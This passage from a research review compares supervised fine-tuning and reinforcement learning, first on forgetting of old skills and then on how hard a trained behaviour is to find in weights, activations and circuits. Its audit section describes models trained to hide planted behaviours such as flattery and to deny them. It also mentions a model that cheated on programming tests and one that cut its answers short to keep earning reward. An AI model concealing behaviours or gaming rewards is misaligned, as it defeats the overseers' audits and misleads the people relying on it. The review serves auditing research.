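| Llama 8B, MMLU | +11.1, −38.5 | +8.6, +0.1 | +14.6, +0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | +25.5, −36.4 | +7.5, +0.8 | +60.4, +0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions | +24.2, −5.6 | +5.7, −2.9 | +17.0, −0.2 |
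| Qwen 7B, MMLU | +9.4, −14.6 | +6.4, +0.6 | +8.4, −0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | +10.4, −29.2 | +11.9, +0.1 | +29.2, +0.3 |

GRPO forgot little even where it learned more than SFT, as on Countdown. REINFORCE is weaker evidence because it often learned less. When Qwen trained on instructions, REINFORCE lost about half a point on other tasks for each point gained, while SFT lost less than a quarter. GRPO's KL penalty doesn't explain its results, since removing it made little difference except when the Llama models trained on instructions.

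### The nearest policy that solves the task

Shenfeld and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why on-policy training changes the model's outputs less. Suppose a prompt has two correct answers, and the original model π₀ gives them probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1. Many policies would always answer correctly, differing only in how they divide the probability between these two answers.

One option is to sample from the model and keep only the correct answers. The first then appears two-thirds of the time and the second one-third. With the trained policy first, the KL divergence in nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural) is

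(2/3) · log( (2/3)/0.2 ) + (1/3) · log( (1/3)/0.1 ) = log(1/0.3) ≈ 1.20

If the SFT labels always give the second answer, it is

1 · log(1/0.1) ≈ 2.30

Both policies are always right, but the second is nearly twice as far from the original. Training on labels that always give the first answer would produce a policy at a distance of 1.61. Filtering the model's own answers produces the closest policy that is always right, so no such policy can have a distance below 1.20. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that filtering produces the closest such policy for any set of answers and any reward of 0 or 1.

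They then describe RL as repeating two steps. The first step filters the current policy's answers for correctness, which gives a target distribution. The second moves the policy as close to that target as the network allows. Their theorem states that this process ends at the policy closest to the original among all the always-correct policies the network can represent.

The theorem assumes:

- a finite set of answers, each treated as a single choice
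- a reward of 0 or 1
- policies that form an exponential family, a mathematically convenient set of distributions, and give every answer some probability
- at least one policy in that family that is always right
- a fit to the target that is exact in every round, or has errors that add up to a finite total

The paper acknowledges that neural networks don't generally form an exponential family. Two of the assumptions also conflict if taken literally, because a policy that gives every answer some probability can't always be right. The theorem makes more sense as a statement about a limit that training approaches.

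It also minimizes the KL divergence with the trained model first, whereas the best predictor of forgetting was the divergence with the original model first. The two orders can give different results. With the original model first, the divergence is infinite for any policy that never gives an answer the original sometimes gave, including every policy that is always right. Comparing the two orders therefore requires the policies in the example to keep some probability, say 1%, on the wrong answers.

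The assumption about the fit also matters, because an RL step moves only part of the way to the target. Suppose the model has a separate adjustable score for each answer, with all wrong answers treated as one. The exact policy gradient for an answer's score is then its probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. The gradient for the likelier correct answer therefore starts twice as large as the gradient for the other, and its lead in probability grows. Following the policy gradient until the model is right 99% of the time gives the middle row of this table.

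| Policy | First correct answer | Second correct answer | KL, trained model first | KL, original model first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered original answers | 66% | 33% | 1.14 | 2.62 |
| Exact policy gradient | 92.5% | 6.5% | 1.35 | 2.71 |
| SFT, almost always the second answer | 0.1% | 98.9% | 2.22 | 3.80 |

In this example, RL does not reach the policy closest to the original, because the fitting errors do not have a finite sum. It still ends much closer to the original than SFT on unlikely labels does, and the KL divergence ranks the three policies the same way in both directions.

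### When the original model's own answers cause forgetting

By this theory, the safest SFT data would be correct answers sampled from the original model. Chen and colleagues found that training on such data caused severe forgetting. After training on its own filtered answers to MMLU questions, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 28.9 points after training on a larger model's answers. When they instead sampled new answers from the current model at the start of each epoch, two Qwen models learned about as much as with ordinary SFT, or more, and forgot little or nothing.

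The theory and the experiment are compatible, because training can move past a nearby target. Chen and colleagues drew only five answers per prompt and trained the smaller models at a learning rate of 0.0001. SFT on a few fixed answers keeps making those answers likelier, even after the model assigns them more probability than the filtered distribution does. The Llama model ended far from where it began, with an estimated KL divergence of 39.3, compared with 4.1 after GRPO. Fresh samples drawn during training correct for this overshoot, because they reflect how much the model has already changed.

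### Cases that KL divergence doesn't explain

KL divergence predicted forgetting less well in Chen and colleagues' experiments. Across two small models, three methods and three tasks, its correlation with forgetting was 0.52, or an R² of about 0.27 for a linear fit. Pooling the tasks probably lowers the correlation, because the divergences reached the hundreds on Countdown but were often below 10 on MMLU.

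The mismatch between KL divergence and forgetting also appears within tasks. GRPO always had the smallest KL divergence and the least forgetting. But between SFT on the model's own answers and SFT on the larger model's answers, the version with the larger divergence forgot less in four of six cases. KL divergence therefore separated RL from SFT but did not reliably predict which kind of SFT would forget more.

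Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, report an RL model that forgot less than an SFT model despite having a larger KL divergence. They suggest looking at circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a particular computation. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, they searched for the attention heads involved in answering chemistry questions. The RL model's circuit kept about 68% of the original heads, compared with 52% for the SFT model's.

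The result is a weaker counterexample than it seems because it uses KL divergence on the old tasks, while Shenfeld and colleagues' predictor uses KL divergence on the new task. The RL run also started from the SFT model, so it shows the effect of RL after SFT rather than instead of it. The circuits compared serve the new task, so keeping those heads doesn't directly explain why the model kept its old skills.

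### Other explanations for RL's advantage

Chen and colleagues simulated forgetting with two bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task, and found that whether RL or SFT forgot more depended on whether the model itself had one bell curve or two. With one, RL forgot more, losing 0.70 of its overlap with the old curve compared with 0.64 for SFT. This fits the theory that RL should forget old skills faster because it concentrates probability on answers that already score well, while SFT spreads probability to cover all the example answers. With two, RL moved one curve to the new task and left the other almost unchanged, while SFT took probability from the old curve and lost 0.12 of the overlap.

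A language model has many kinds of answers, so the two-curve version is more realistic. But SFT's learning rate in that simulation was 15 times RL's, because at RL's rate SFT failed to learn the new task in the time allowed. The simulation therefore can't separate the effect of the loss from the effect of the learning rate.

In *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on seven image-and-text tasks in sequence. On average, accuracy ended 10.4 points below its peak with SFT and 2.3 points below with GRPO. They suggest that RL updates selectively, since GRPO skips prompts whose sampled answers all get the same reward, whereas SFT always pushes the model towards the example answer.

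This overlaps with the on-policy explanation. Even in plain REINFORCE, with a reward of 0 or 1, a prompt the model never solves gives no gradient, and a prompt it always solves gives a gradient that averages to zero. The selectivity comes from rewarding the model's own answers, so it doesn't depend on GRPO's way of computing the advantage.

Before training on each task, Lai and colleagues also removed the prompts that the model failed on every time. If RL already ignored these prompts, removing them should have changed little, but the average loss rose from 2.3 to 4.5 points. Some of the removed prompts may have become solvable later in training. Lai and colleagues describe their explanation as empirical and haven't measured interference between tasks directly. Their comparison used a learning rate ten times higher for SFT than for RL, and on one task, questions about medical images, SFT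 reached 62.2% while GRPO reached only 41.3%. Some of RL's stability could therefore come from smaller steps or from learning less.

In *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026) ask how correct examples can damage a skill at all. Their answer is that SFT also teaches the model how its teacher phrases things. Suppose a model can express one answer as "yes" or "correct" and the opposite as "no" or "incorrect", and it outputs whichever phrase has the highest score. On an old question whose answer is yes, these are its scores before and after SFT on a new task:

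| Phrase | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| yes | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| correct | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| no | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| incorrect | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The new teacher preferred "no" to "incorrect" but had no preference between "yes" and "correct". The average score of the two negative phrases is still 0.8, so the model hasn't become more inclined to disagree in general. But "no" now has the highest score, so the model gets the old question wrong. An RL reward that accepts either phrase doesn't favor one over the other.

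Liang and colleagues prove a version of this for a simple linear classifier. SFT on the new task causes some error on the old one, at least for a limited period of training, while RL causes none. The proof assumes exact average updates and a starting model that answers the old task perfectly and has no preference among equivalent phrases. It also requires the teacher's preference to be stronger for one answer than for the other. Real models have preferences, and RL can strengthen them, as the policy-gradient calculation above shows. The theorem is therefore better evidence that style can cause forgetting under SFT than that it can't under RL.

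### SFT with lower learning rates and smaller batches

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, found that careful tuning often prevents forgetting in ordinary SFT, which suggests that the source of the answers isn't decisive. They repeated the setting in which SFT had forgotten most in Chen and colleagues' experiments, the 8-billion-weight Llama model trained on MMLU. With a lower learning rate and smaller batches, SFT matched GRPO's score on MMLU and lost essentially nothing on the other tasks. Smaller batches mean more updates in each pass through the data, so small steps can still add up to enough learning.

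On a tool-use task with a 7-billion-weight Qwen model, the gentler settings lowered the new-task score by 1.03 points but preserved 9.27 more points on the old tasks. The tool-use test has 97 questions, so the drop equals one question on average. A developer who chose settings by the new-task score alone would have picked the version that forgot heavily. With gentler settings, a model that had learned chemistry could also learn tool use through SFT without losing its chemistry performance.

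Their main on-policy comparison was self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), a form of on-policy distillation in which the teacher is a copy of the student that can see the example answer. SDFT worked well over a wider range of settings than SFT, but it could also cause severe forgetting when tuned only for the new task. On-policy data may therefore make forgetting easier to avoid, but it may not be the only way to avoid it.

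Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate. SFT forgot less but never reached the same new-task score, even after ten passes through the data. They trained on the model's own answers and don't report trying smaller batches. Shenfeld and colleagues varied the batch size, but their lowest learning rate for SFT was 0.00001, so they may have missed lower rates that work.

*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) also found that a higher SFT learning rate damaged a model's general helpfulness much more, even though the KL divergence rose only slightly. This is another sign that KL divergence doesn't fully measure forgetting.

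### When RL forgets

RL doesn't always preserve old skills. In Lai and colleagues' experiments, an RL method called ReMax lost 12.1 points on MMLU-Pro when the prompt asked the model to reason first, while SFT lost 16.9. GRPO without its KL penalty lost 12.4 points on POPE, a test of whether a model reports objects that aren't in an image, while SFT lost 5.2. Both RL models improved on the same tests when they answered directly, so RL may have damaged how they reasoned in words rather than what they knew or saw.

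In Chen and colleagues' simulation with two bell curves, RL also began to forget when the new task was far from anything the model already did. Staying near the original policy no longer helps when no nearby policy solves the task. None of these experiments shows RL forgetting as much as SFT across a whole set of benchmarks.

### Whether changing fewer weights protects old skills

The most direct evidence against sparsity as the cause is Shenfeld and colleagues' 32-bit runs, in which sparsity vanished but performance stayed the same. If unchanged weights had been protecting the old skills, changing nearly all of them should have increased forgetting. The paper gives no scores for these runs and doesn't specify whether "performance" includes the old tasks, although the comparison is part of its search for what predicts forgetting.

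If most of those weights moved only slightly, RL might still protect old skills through the size of its changes rather than their number. The L1 change in ParityMNIST is a direct test of this idea, and it was the worst predictor of forgetting among the measures with a score. Some networks changed a lot without forgetting, and others forgot after changing very little.

Sparse updates can also have large effects. Lu and colleagues raised a model's maths score by more than 20 points by deleting fewer than 0.05% of its weights, and an update that small could presumably do as much harm as good. SimPO may also show this. More than three-quarters of the weights in two public SimPO models were unchanged, and SimPO caused about as much forgetting as SFT in the chemistry experiment. However, nobody has reported the sparsity of the SimPO runs in that experiment, and their learning rates may have been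 high enough to make the updates dense.

*Simple Recipe Works* (2026) trained robot models on one task after another and found little forgetting with RL but a large amount with SFT. The RL runs used LoRA, which does not limit updates to a small set of positions, so the models retained old skills without sparse updates.

Sparsity and low forgetting could still occur together because they share a cause. A lower learning rate leaves more bfloat16 weights unchanged, and it also reduced forgetting in Joshi and colleagues' experiments. Developers usually train with lower learning rates in RL than in SFT, so a survey of public models could find less forgetting in models with sparser updates, even if leaving weights unchanged does not itself reduce forgetting.

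Researchers could test whether sparsity itself reduces forgetting by running SFT on all of a model's weights and, separately, on a random 20% of them. They would then compare old-task scores among runs that learned the new task equally well and shifted the model's outputs by the same KL divergence. If the restricted runs forgot less, sparsity itself would be protective. A third set of runs, limited to the weights that RL had changed, would show whether it matters which weights are trained as well as how many.

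## Finding a trained behaviour after supervised and reinforcement learning

Researchers who check a model for unwanted behaviour often want to know which part of the network produces it, so that they can recognize it in other models or remove it. There is little evidence that this part is easier to find after RL than after SFT, even though RL changes perhaps a fifth of a model's stored weights and SFT changes nearly all of them. The weights that RL changes are too numerous, and too similar from one task to the next, for researchers to identify a particular behaviour from them. Researchers have also worked out what some SFT models learned just by examining their internal activity.

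### The changed weights as a map

One good reason to look for a trained behaviour among the changed weights is that, if two models differ only in certain weights, those weights must account for every difference in their behaviour. Mukherjee and colleagues go further and describe RL as working on "a small and consistently active subnetwork", which contained about 20% of the weights in their PRIME run.

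If RL changes 20% of the weights in a 7-billion-weight model, it changes 1.4 billion. The grafts that Panigrahi and colleagues found after SFT contained fewer than 8,500 weights, about 0.01% of a much smaller model. The same proportion of 7 billion weights would be 700,000, and RL changes 2,000 times as many. RL also changes weights in nearly every matrix. A Qwen2.5 model of this size has 196 large matrices in its layers, so each contains about 7 million changed weights on average.

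Knowing which weights changed therefore barely shortens a search. Finding one weight by repeatedly halving the list of candidates takes about 33 steps with 7 billion weights and about 30 with 1.4 billion. RL with plain SGD leaves a much shorter list, about 800,000 visibly changed weights in a model with 8 billion, but even that list would locate a behaviour only if copying those weights restored it.

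A list of changed weights can identify a behaviour only if the list would have been different without that behaviour. Zhu and colleagues report that RL changes largely the same weights whatever the data or algorithm. If training changes much the same weights for maths as for programming, the list mostly reflects the starting model, or simply the sizes of its weights.

Too many weights would remain if a researcher tried to subtract the shared part by training a control model on another task and keeping only the weights that changed in the first run but not in the control. In the comparison across random seeds, two DPO runs on the same data each changed 36.7% of the weights and shared about 60% of those changes. The rest, about 14.5% of the whole model, changed in one run but not in the other. In a model with 8 billion weights, that would be about 1.2 billion weights that differ by chance.

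The list of changed weights also depends on the number format. In Shenfeld and colleagues' 32-bit runs, it grew to include nearly every weight in the network, while performance stayed the same. Changing the format can't move a behaviour, so the listed weights can't be its location.

### Reading a behaviour from activations

A change to every weight can have a very simple effect on activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer as a model processes text. Researchers can look at activations instead of inspecting the weights one by one, so SFT does not necessarily hide a behaviour by changing nearly every weight.

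Suppose that training adds an update Δ to a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, and that x is the matrix's input. The update changes the output by Δx. Here are two possible updates, where u and v are fixed lists of numbers and I is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere:

dense update: Δ = uvᵀ, so Δx = (v · x) u

sparse update: Δ = 0.01 · I, so Δx = 0.01 · x

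The dense update can change all 16.8 million weights, but it moves the output along the same direction u for every input. The sparse update changes only 4,096 weights, or 0.02%, and moves the output in a different direction for every input. A researcher comparing activations before and after training would therefore notice the dense update more easily.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found this kind of constant effect in real models. They ran the original and fine-tuned versions of each model on 10,000 samples of ordinary text unrelated to the fine-tuning data. At the middle layer, they took the difference between the two versions' activations at each of the first five tokens and averaged it over all the samples.

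They then turned the averages into words in two ways. First, they inserted an average into a prompt and looked at the tokens the model ranked as most likely to come next. Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning data. Second, they steered the model by adding a multiple of the average to its activations while it generated text. When steered this way, a model trained on risky financial advice began recommending high-growth stocks after being asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

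The 33 fine-tuned models had between 1 billion and 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, and six had learned to play a word-guessing game. Another six showed emergent misalignment, in which training on bad advice in one field makes a model behave badly in others. The last had learned to express a love of cats after training on lists of numbers. An agent based on GPT-5 tried to work out what each model had learned, either with the activation results or only by questioning the models.

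| Information available to the agent | Prompts allowed | Identified the broad subject | Also got most details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

(The last two columns give the share of models on which the agent scored at least 2 and at least 4 out of 5.)

Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. If every training example concerns the same subject, a model can lower its loss by always favouring that subject. In three models, they replaced the activations along the trace's direction with those of the original model. This raised loss on the fine-tuning data in all three, so the trace had helped there. In two of them it also lowered loss on ordinary text, where the trace had been harmful.

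Mixing in unrelated text weakened the traces. Adding 4,000 ordinary samples to 40,000 training documents reduced them a lot, and with 40,000 ordinary samples the agent's average score was no longer above 2 in any setting. But the smallest Llama model also learned the false facts less well, so some of the fading may be due to a weaker behaviour. Broad chat training left minimal traces or none.

These results contradict the claim that SFT necessarily hides what a model has learned. They don't show that SFT makes a behaviour easier to find than RL does, since none of the 33 models learned its behaviour through RL. The traces also changed with the variety of the training data, which need not affect how many weights change.

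A broad behaviour doesn't need many trainable parameters either. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), which retests emergent misalignment, uses a set-up from earlier work that produced the effect with a single rank-1 LoRA adapter. This result doesn't show that ordinary fine-tuning would put the behaviour in the same matrix.

### Internal features after SFT and RL

Comparing the activations of SFT and RL models tests more directly which is easier to search. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, trained each of two Qwen models, with 4 billion and 7 billion weights, once with SFT and once with RL on the same maths dataset. They compared each trained model with its original using a crosscoder, a small network that rebuilds both models' activations from a shared list of features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to a recognizable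 pattern in the text.

Each feature has a separate output vector for each model. If s is the size of the vector for the trained model and s₀ the size for the original, then

specificity = s / (s₀ + s)

A feature that both models use equally scores 0.5. A feature scores 0.8 if its vector is four times as large in the trained model as in the original, and 1 if the original doesn't use it at all.

Most features scored near 0.5 after either method, but SFT produced many features above 0.8 and some near 1, while RL produced few at either extreme. SFT's most distinctive features appeared early in training and mostly stayed the same. RL's 50 most distinctive features changed almost completely between saved checkpoints until near the end of training.

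By this measure, a researcher looking for new features would have more to find after SFT than after RL. RL mostly adjusted features that the original model already had, which are harder to recognize as the product of training. This is the opposite of what one would expect from the counts of changed weights.

The two methods did not produce equally skilled models, though. On MATH500, the smaller model scored 68.4% after SFT and 77.0% after RL, and the larger one scored 69.2% and 71.4%. The SFT models also learned from a teacher's complete reasoning, while the RL models received a score for the final answer, so the extra features may come from the teacher's style rather than from the supervised loss.

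Shi and colleagues then searched for features responsible for RL's improvement on general tests outside maths. They took the questions that the RL model got right and the original got wrong, and kept the features that were more active in the RL model on all five tests. This left 50 features in the smaller model and 16 in the larger. Switching these features off in the RL models lowered scores on these questions by 14 to 46 percentage points, and turning them up in the original models raised scores by 12.5 to 55.6 points.

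The choice of questions exaggerates both effects. The questions were selected because the original model failed them, so it starts at 0% and any disturbance can only raise its score. OpenBookQA and SciQ each offer four answers, so random guessing would score about 25%. Guessing could explain the larger model's gain of 12.5 points on OpenBookQA, but not its gain of 55.6 points on SciQ. Making similar changes to randomly chosen features would show how much of the effect depends on these particular features. The search compares only RL models with the originals, so there is no matching figure for SFT.

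Steering a single feature can sometimes change an RL model's behaviour. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) studied a 3-billion-weight Qwen model that had learned to use software tools through RL. Steering one feature belonging only to the RL model produced the largest effect. But the crosscoder needed for this kind of test reserves some features for each model in advance, so finding an RL-only feature is weak evidence that RL created something new.

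The features found also depend on the tool used to define them, much as the number format affects which weights count as changed. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) analysed activations with several kinds of feature dictionary. One kind used 32 features at a time and others used more than 5,000. Matching individual features between these two groups worked hardly better than chance, but all the dictionaries showed the same broad change, with formatting features becoming stronger and content features weaker.

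Summary measures of activations can be just as hard to interpret. *Control-Diverse Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) repeated three measures that earlier researchers had proposed as signs of RL. Two changed in the expected direction in all 12 comparisons. The third couldn't show what RL had changed, because it was 0.219 for one RL method and 0.008 for another on the same maths test, even though both models worked equally well.

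### Circuits and chance

Circuits give a coarser map than features because they consist of whole components, such as attention heads. Rojas Nunez and colleagues looked for the heads responsible for a model's chemistry answers. They learned a mask over all the heads, with a penalty on its size, and tested which heads could change the answer when given their activations from a different question.

The resulting circuits were not very local. The original model's circuit contained 297 heads (51.6% of the total), the SFT model's about 265 (46.0%), and the RL model's about 296 (51.4%).

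Because the circuits are large, they would overlap somewhat even by chance. A random 46.0% of the heads, the size of the SFT circuit, would include about 46% of the original circuit. The SFT circuit included 52%, which is only slightly more. The RL circuit included 68%, clearly more than the roughly 51% expected by chance. Repeating the search on the original model would show how much of the difference between the circuits comes from the search itself.

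Rojas Nunez and colleagues also found that SFT concentrated the task in a smaller group of heads that were both necessary and sufficient, while RL spread it over many. If this held more widely, important heads would be easier to find after SFT. But the RL run started from the SFT model, which again confounds the comparison.

Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, avoided that problem by training nine versions of the model from one checkpoint. They wanted the model to rely more on evidence in its prompt. SFT on examples with conflicting evidence increased this reliance moderately, and DPO raised it almost to the maximum on prompts like those it trained on. Five versions of GRPO made little difference, even where the score they rewarded improved.

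After SFT or DPO, the model largely used the same attention heads as before. Gupta and Gupta also found a direction in the original model's activations associated with relying on the prompt. Subtracting this direction suppressed the gains from both methods, and adding it to the original model reproduced 35% of DPO's gain. The new behaviour therefore depended heavily on a mechanism the model had before fine-tuning.

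The experiment can't compare where the behaviour is located after SFT and after on-policy RL, because GRPO hardly produced the behaviour. DPO did produce it, but DPO trained on fixed pairs of answers, so it was not on-policy. A fair comparison needs the behaviour to be equally strong after each method.

### Locating a behaviour and changing it

Even when researchers know which components carry a behaviour, changing the weights of those components may not remove it. For example, a two-step calculation might multiply its input by 1 and then by 2, so an input of 1 gives 2. If training raises the first multiplier to 3, the output becomes 6. Replacing the second step's output with its old value of 2 restores the old behaviour, but resetting the second multiplier does nothing, because training never changed it.

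Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, found a similar situation in language models. They studied what they call caving, in which a model that answers a multiple-choice question correctly without a hint switches to a wrong answer when the prompt suggests it, for example with "I think the answer is B." They looked for attention heads that caused the switch by replacing each head's output with its output on the same question without the hint.

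In three models with 7 billion to 9 billion weights, replacing the outputs of eight attention heads reversed 69% to 92% of the switches across four kinds of hint. Replacing the outputs of eight random heads reversed at most 8%. In these tests, caving therefore depended largely on a few heads.

Gupta and colleagues copied the pretrained query and output weights back into those heads, which should have reduced caving if alignment training had produced it by changing those weights. Caving barely changed. Copying weights can affect caving in this set-up, since copying the SFT model's early layers into the pretrained model increased it. The result covers only some of the weights, but it shows that finding the heads that carry a behaviour does not necessarily identify which weights training changed to produce it.

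Most of the pretrained models already caved when given a question as plain text. In chat format, they looked resistant because they rarely answered correctly to begin with. Fine-tuning a pretrained Llama model on about 200 ordinary assistant conversations, with no hints in them, made it cave in chat format as often as a model trained on 939,000 examples. So a search for the training examples that taught the model to cave might find nothing unusual.

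The same study offers evidence about on-policy RL, because two of its model families, Tulu 3 and OLMo 2, have public checkpoints from before and after a final stage of RL with verifiable rewards. The hint's effect on the answer grew during this stage in 12 of 13 tests. (The exception was a 70-billion-weight model in which RL had changed the weights 45 times less than in the 8-billion-weight version.)

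To find out where this increase came from, Gupta and colleagues made each checkpoint use the other's attention patterns in six middle layers, just below the heads that attended most to the hinted answer. Attention patterns determine how much a token draws on each earlier one. The swap moved the hint's effect 61% to 73% of the way to the other checkpoint's level. Matching the attention of the later heads alone had no such effect in Tulu and produced less than half of the change in OLMo.

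The researchers used random sets of layers as a control. In Tulu, some of the first sets included a layer with an important head and moved the effect as much as the middle layers did, which broke a rule the researchers had set in advance. New sets without that layer all moved it by less than 30%. The result comes from one pair of checkpoints in each family, and the swap replaces intermediate results rather than weights, so it doesn't identify which weight changes caused the increase.

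An edit in the right place can still do harm. In a small Gemma model, reducing attention to the hint to a tenth of its normal level removed 75% of the caving that the hint caused, but also 76% of the accuracy gained when the hint was correct. The same mechanism produced both effects, so weakening it could not reduce the caving without also reducing the accuracy gain.

### Audits of models with hidden behaviours

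An auditor may not need to locate a behaviour in the weights if they can detect it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how the training method affects detection. They trained 56 versions of a Llama model with 70 billion weights, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests.

Half the models learned their behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it, and the other half from 40,000 synthetic documents that described it. A second stage trained them not to admit to it. Some were trained with SFT on evasive answers, and others with KTO, which made evasive answers more likely and admissions less likely. An agent then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The researchers ran the agent 16 times with each set of tools.

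Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of attempts when the model had learned its behaviour from documents and its evasiveness from SFT, and in 22.2% when it had learned them from demonstrations and KTO respectively. Tools that examine or change activations helped only in the easiest case. This table shows how five of them changed the agent's average success, compared with questioning the model alone.

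| Source of the behaviour | Training to conceal it | Change with activation tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | SFT | +6.7 points |
| Demonstrations | SFT | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 points |
| Demonstrations | KTO | −3.8 points |

The document-trained models' weakness came partly from their training data. The best tool made a model continue plain text without the usual chat format, much as it had done while learning from documents. With a second model writing varied openings, this tool identified the behaviour in 86.6% of attempts after SFT concealment and 82.6% after KTO.

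The low success with KTO isn't evidence about on-policy RL, because KTO trained on fixed examples and was used only to teach the models to conceal behaviours they had all learned through SFT. KTO also used half of SFT's learning rate and included the confessions as negative examples, while SFT used only the corrected answers. The models also differed in how strongly they showed their behaviours, which would affect how often an agent noticed them.

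Audit success varied by more than a factor of two, even though all the models used LoRA adapters in both stages and did not deliberately differ in how many weights could change. The audits therefore suggest that a comparison of SFT and RL must control for the form of the training data and for concealment.

An agent can also find a clue without recognizing what it means. In a model that cheated on programming tests, one activation tool picked out features related to the format of competitive programming problems. In response, the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and usually missed the cheating.

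An audit can also miss a behaviour learned in RL if it appears only on the training problems. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, one heavily trained model shortened its answers from 205 tokens to 9 on its training problems, because a bare answer still earned the reward. It kept writing solutions of normal length on other maths problems, so an auditor who tried only those would have missed the change.

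### A matched comparison

Researchers could test whether SFT or RL makes a behaviour easier to locate by using each method to train the same harmless behaviour. For example, the model could learn to recommend a made-up brand of tea whenever someone mentions breakfast. This behaviour would be easy to score, and the original model would almost never show it.

This rarity would be a problem for RL, which can reward only behaviour that the model already shows. If the tea appeared in 0.1% of answers and RL sampled eight answers to each prompt, only about 0.8% of prompts would produce at least one example. A short stage of SFT could raise the rate to 10%, and about 57% of prompts would then produce at least one. All runs, including the SFT runs, should start from the resulting model, and researchers should measure changes relative to it.

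Three training methods would separate the main differences between SFT and RL:

- SFT on answers from another model
- SFT on the starting model's own answers, filtered for the behaviour
- on-policy RL that rewards the behaviour

All three methods would use the same prompts. Researchers would repeat the runs with AdamW and with SGD, at two learning rates for each optimizer, and with and without an equal amount of unrelated training data. SGD would need larger learning rates than AdamW, but each optimizer's rates would be the same for all three methods. Three random seeds for every combination would make 72 runs. Every run should keep 32-bit master weights, and the researchers should test the final models in both 32-bit format and bfloat16.

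Training would stop when the tea appeared in, say, 80% of answers to new breakfast prompts. Otherwise, a method could seem to make the behaviour easier to find only because it made the behaviour stronger. If some runs never reached 80%, the methods could be compared at a lower level that all of them reached.

The two main tests would copy a small set of weight changes into the starting model, or undo them in the trained model. If B is the share of answers that mention the tea, the results are

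recovery = (B after copying − B at the start) / (B after training − B at the start)

removal = (B after training − B after undoing) / (B after training − B at the start)

Suppose training raises the rate of the behaviour from 10% to 80%. If copying a set of weight changes into the original model gives a rate of 66%, recovery is 80%. If undoing the same changes in the trained model leaves the rate at 59%, removal is 30%. That set would be nearly sufficient for the behaviour, but most of the behaviour would survive without it.

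Researchers should search for the best set of weights at each of several fixed sizes, perhaps from 1,000 to 10 million weights, so that they treat RL and SFT updates equally. They should compare each set with random sets that have the same number of weights from every matrix and the same distribution of weight magnitudes. Otherwise, a set might work better only because it contained more small weights. They should also run each search on an update with randomized signs to check whether the search can create the behaviour on its own.

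A separate test would give every trained model to the same auditing agent, with the same tools and number of prompts. Some models should be trained on an unrelated habit, to measure how often the agent reports a behaviour that isn't there. Thousands of prompts to one model still test only one training run, so a difference between methods would need to be larger than the differences between seeds.

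The results would also show whether planted behaviours are representative of those that models acquire in ordinary training. Many test models learn the planted behaviour through SFT on narrow data, while the behaviours that worry developers may come from RL or from a combination of many training stages.

| Possible result | Meaning for planted test behaviours |
|---|---|
| SFT and RL need equally large sets, and audits succeed equally often | SFT could stand in for RL when planting behaviours of this kind |
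| The behaviour is easier to find after SFT | Success on SFT test models would overstate how well a tool works after RL |
| The behaviour is easier to find after RL | SFT test models would be the harder test |
| SFT and RL differ only when their learning rates do | Test models should copy the learning rates of real training |
| The optimizer matters more than the method | Results from models trained with SGD shouldn't be applied to models trained with AdamW |
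| Unrelated data makes the behaviour hard to find after every method | Narrowly trained test models are too easy, whichever method planted the behaviour |
| Copying works but undoing doesn't | Finding one sufficient set wouldn't show how to remove the behaviour |
| Copying works but audits fail | Small grafts wouldn't show that an auditor could discover the behaviour |

Even if the results for SFT and RL matched closely, they would apply first to planted behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that behaviours that emerge more diffusely may be harder to audit than those researchers train in directly. Researchers could test this with caving, which nobody planted and which became stronger during RL in public models. They could copy small parts of the RL update into Tulu 3's DPO checkpoint and check whether any part reproduces the increase.
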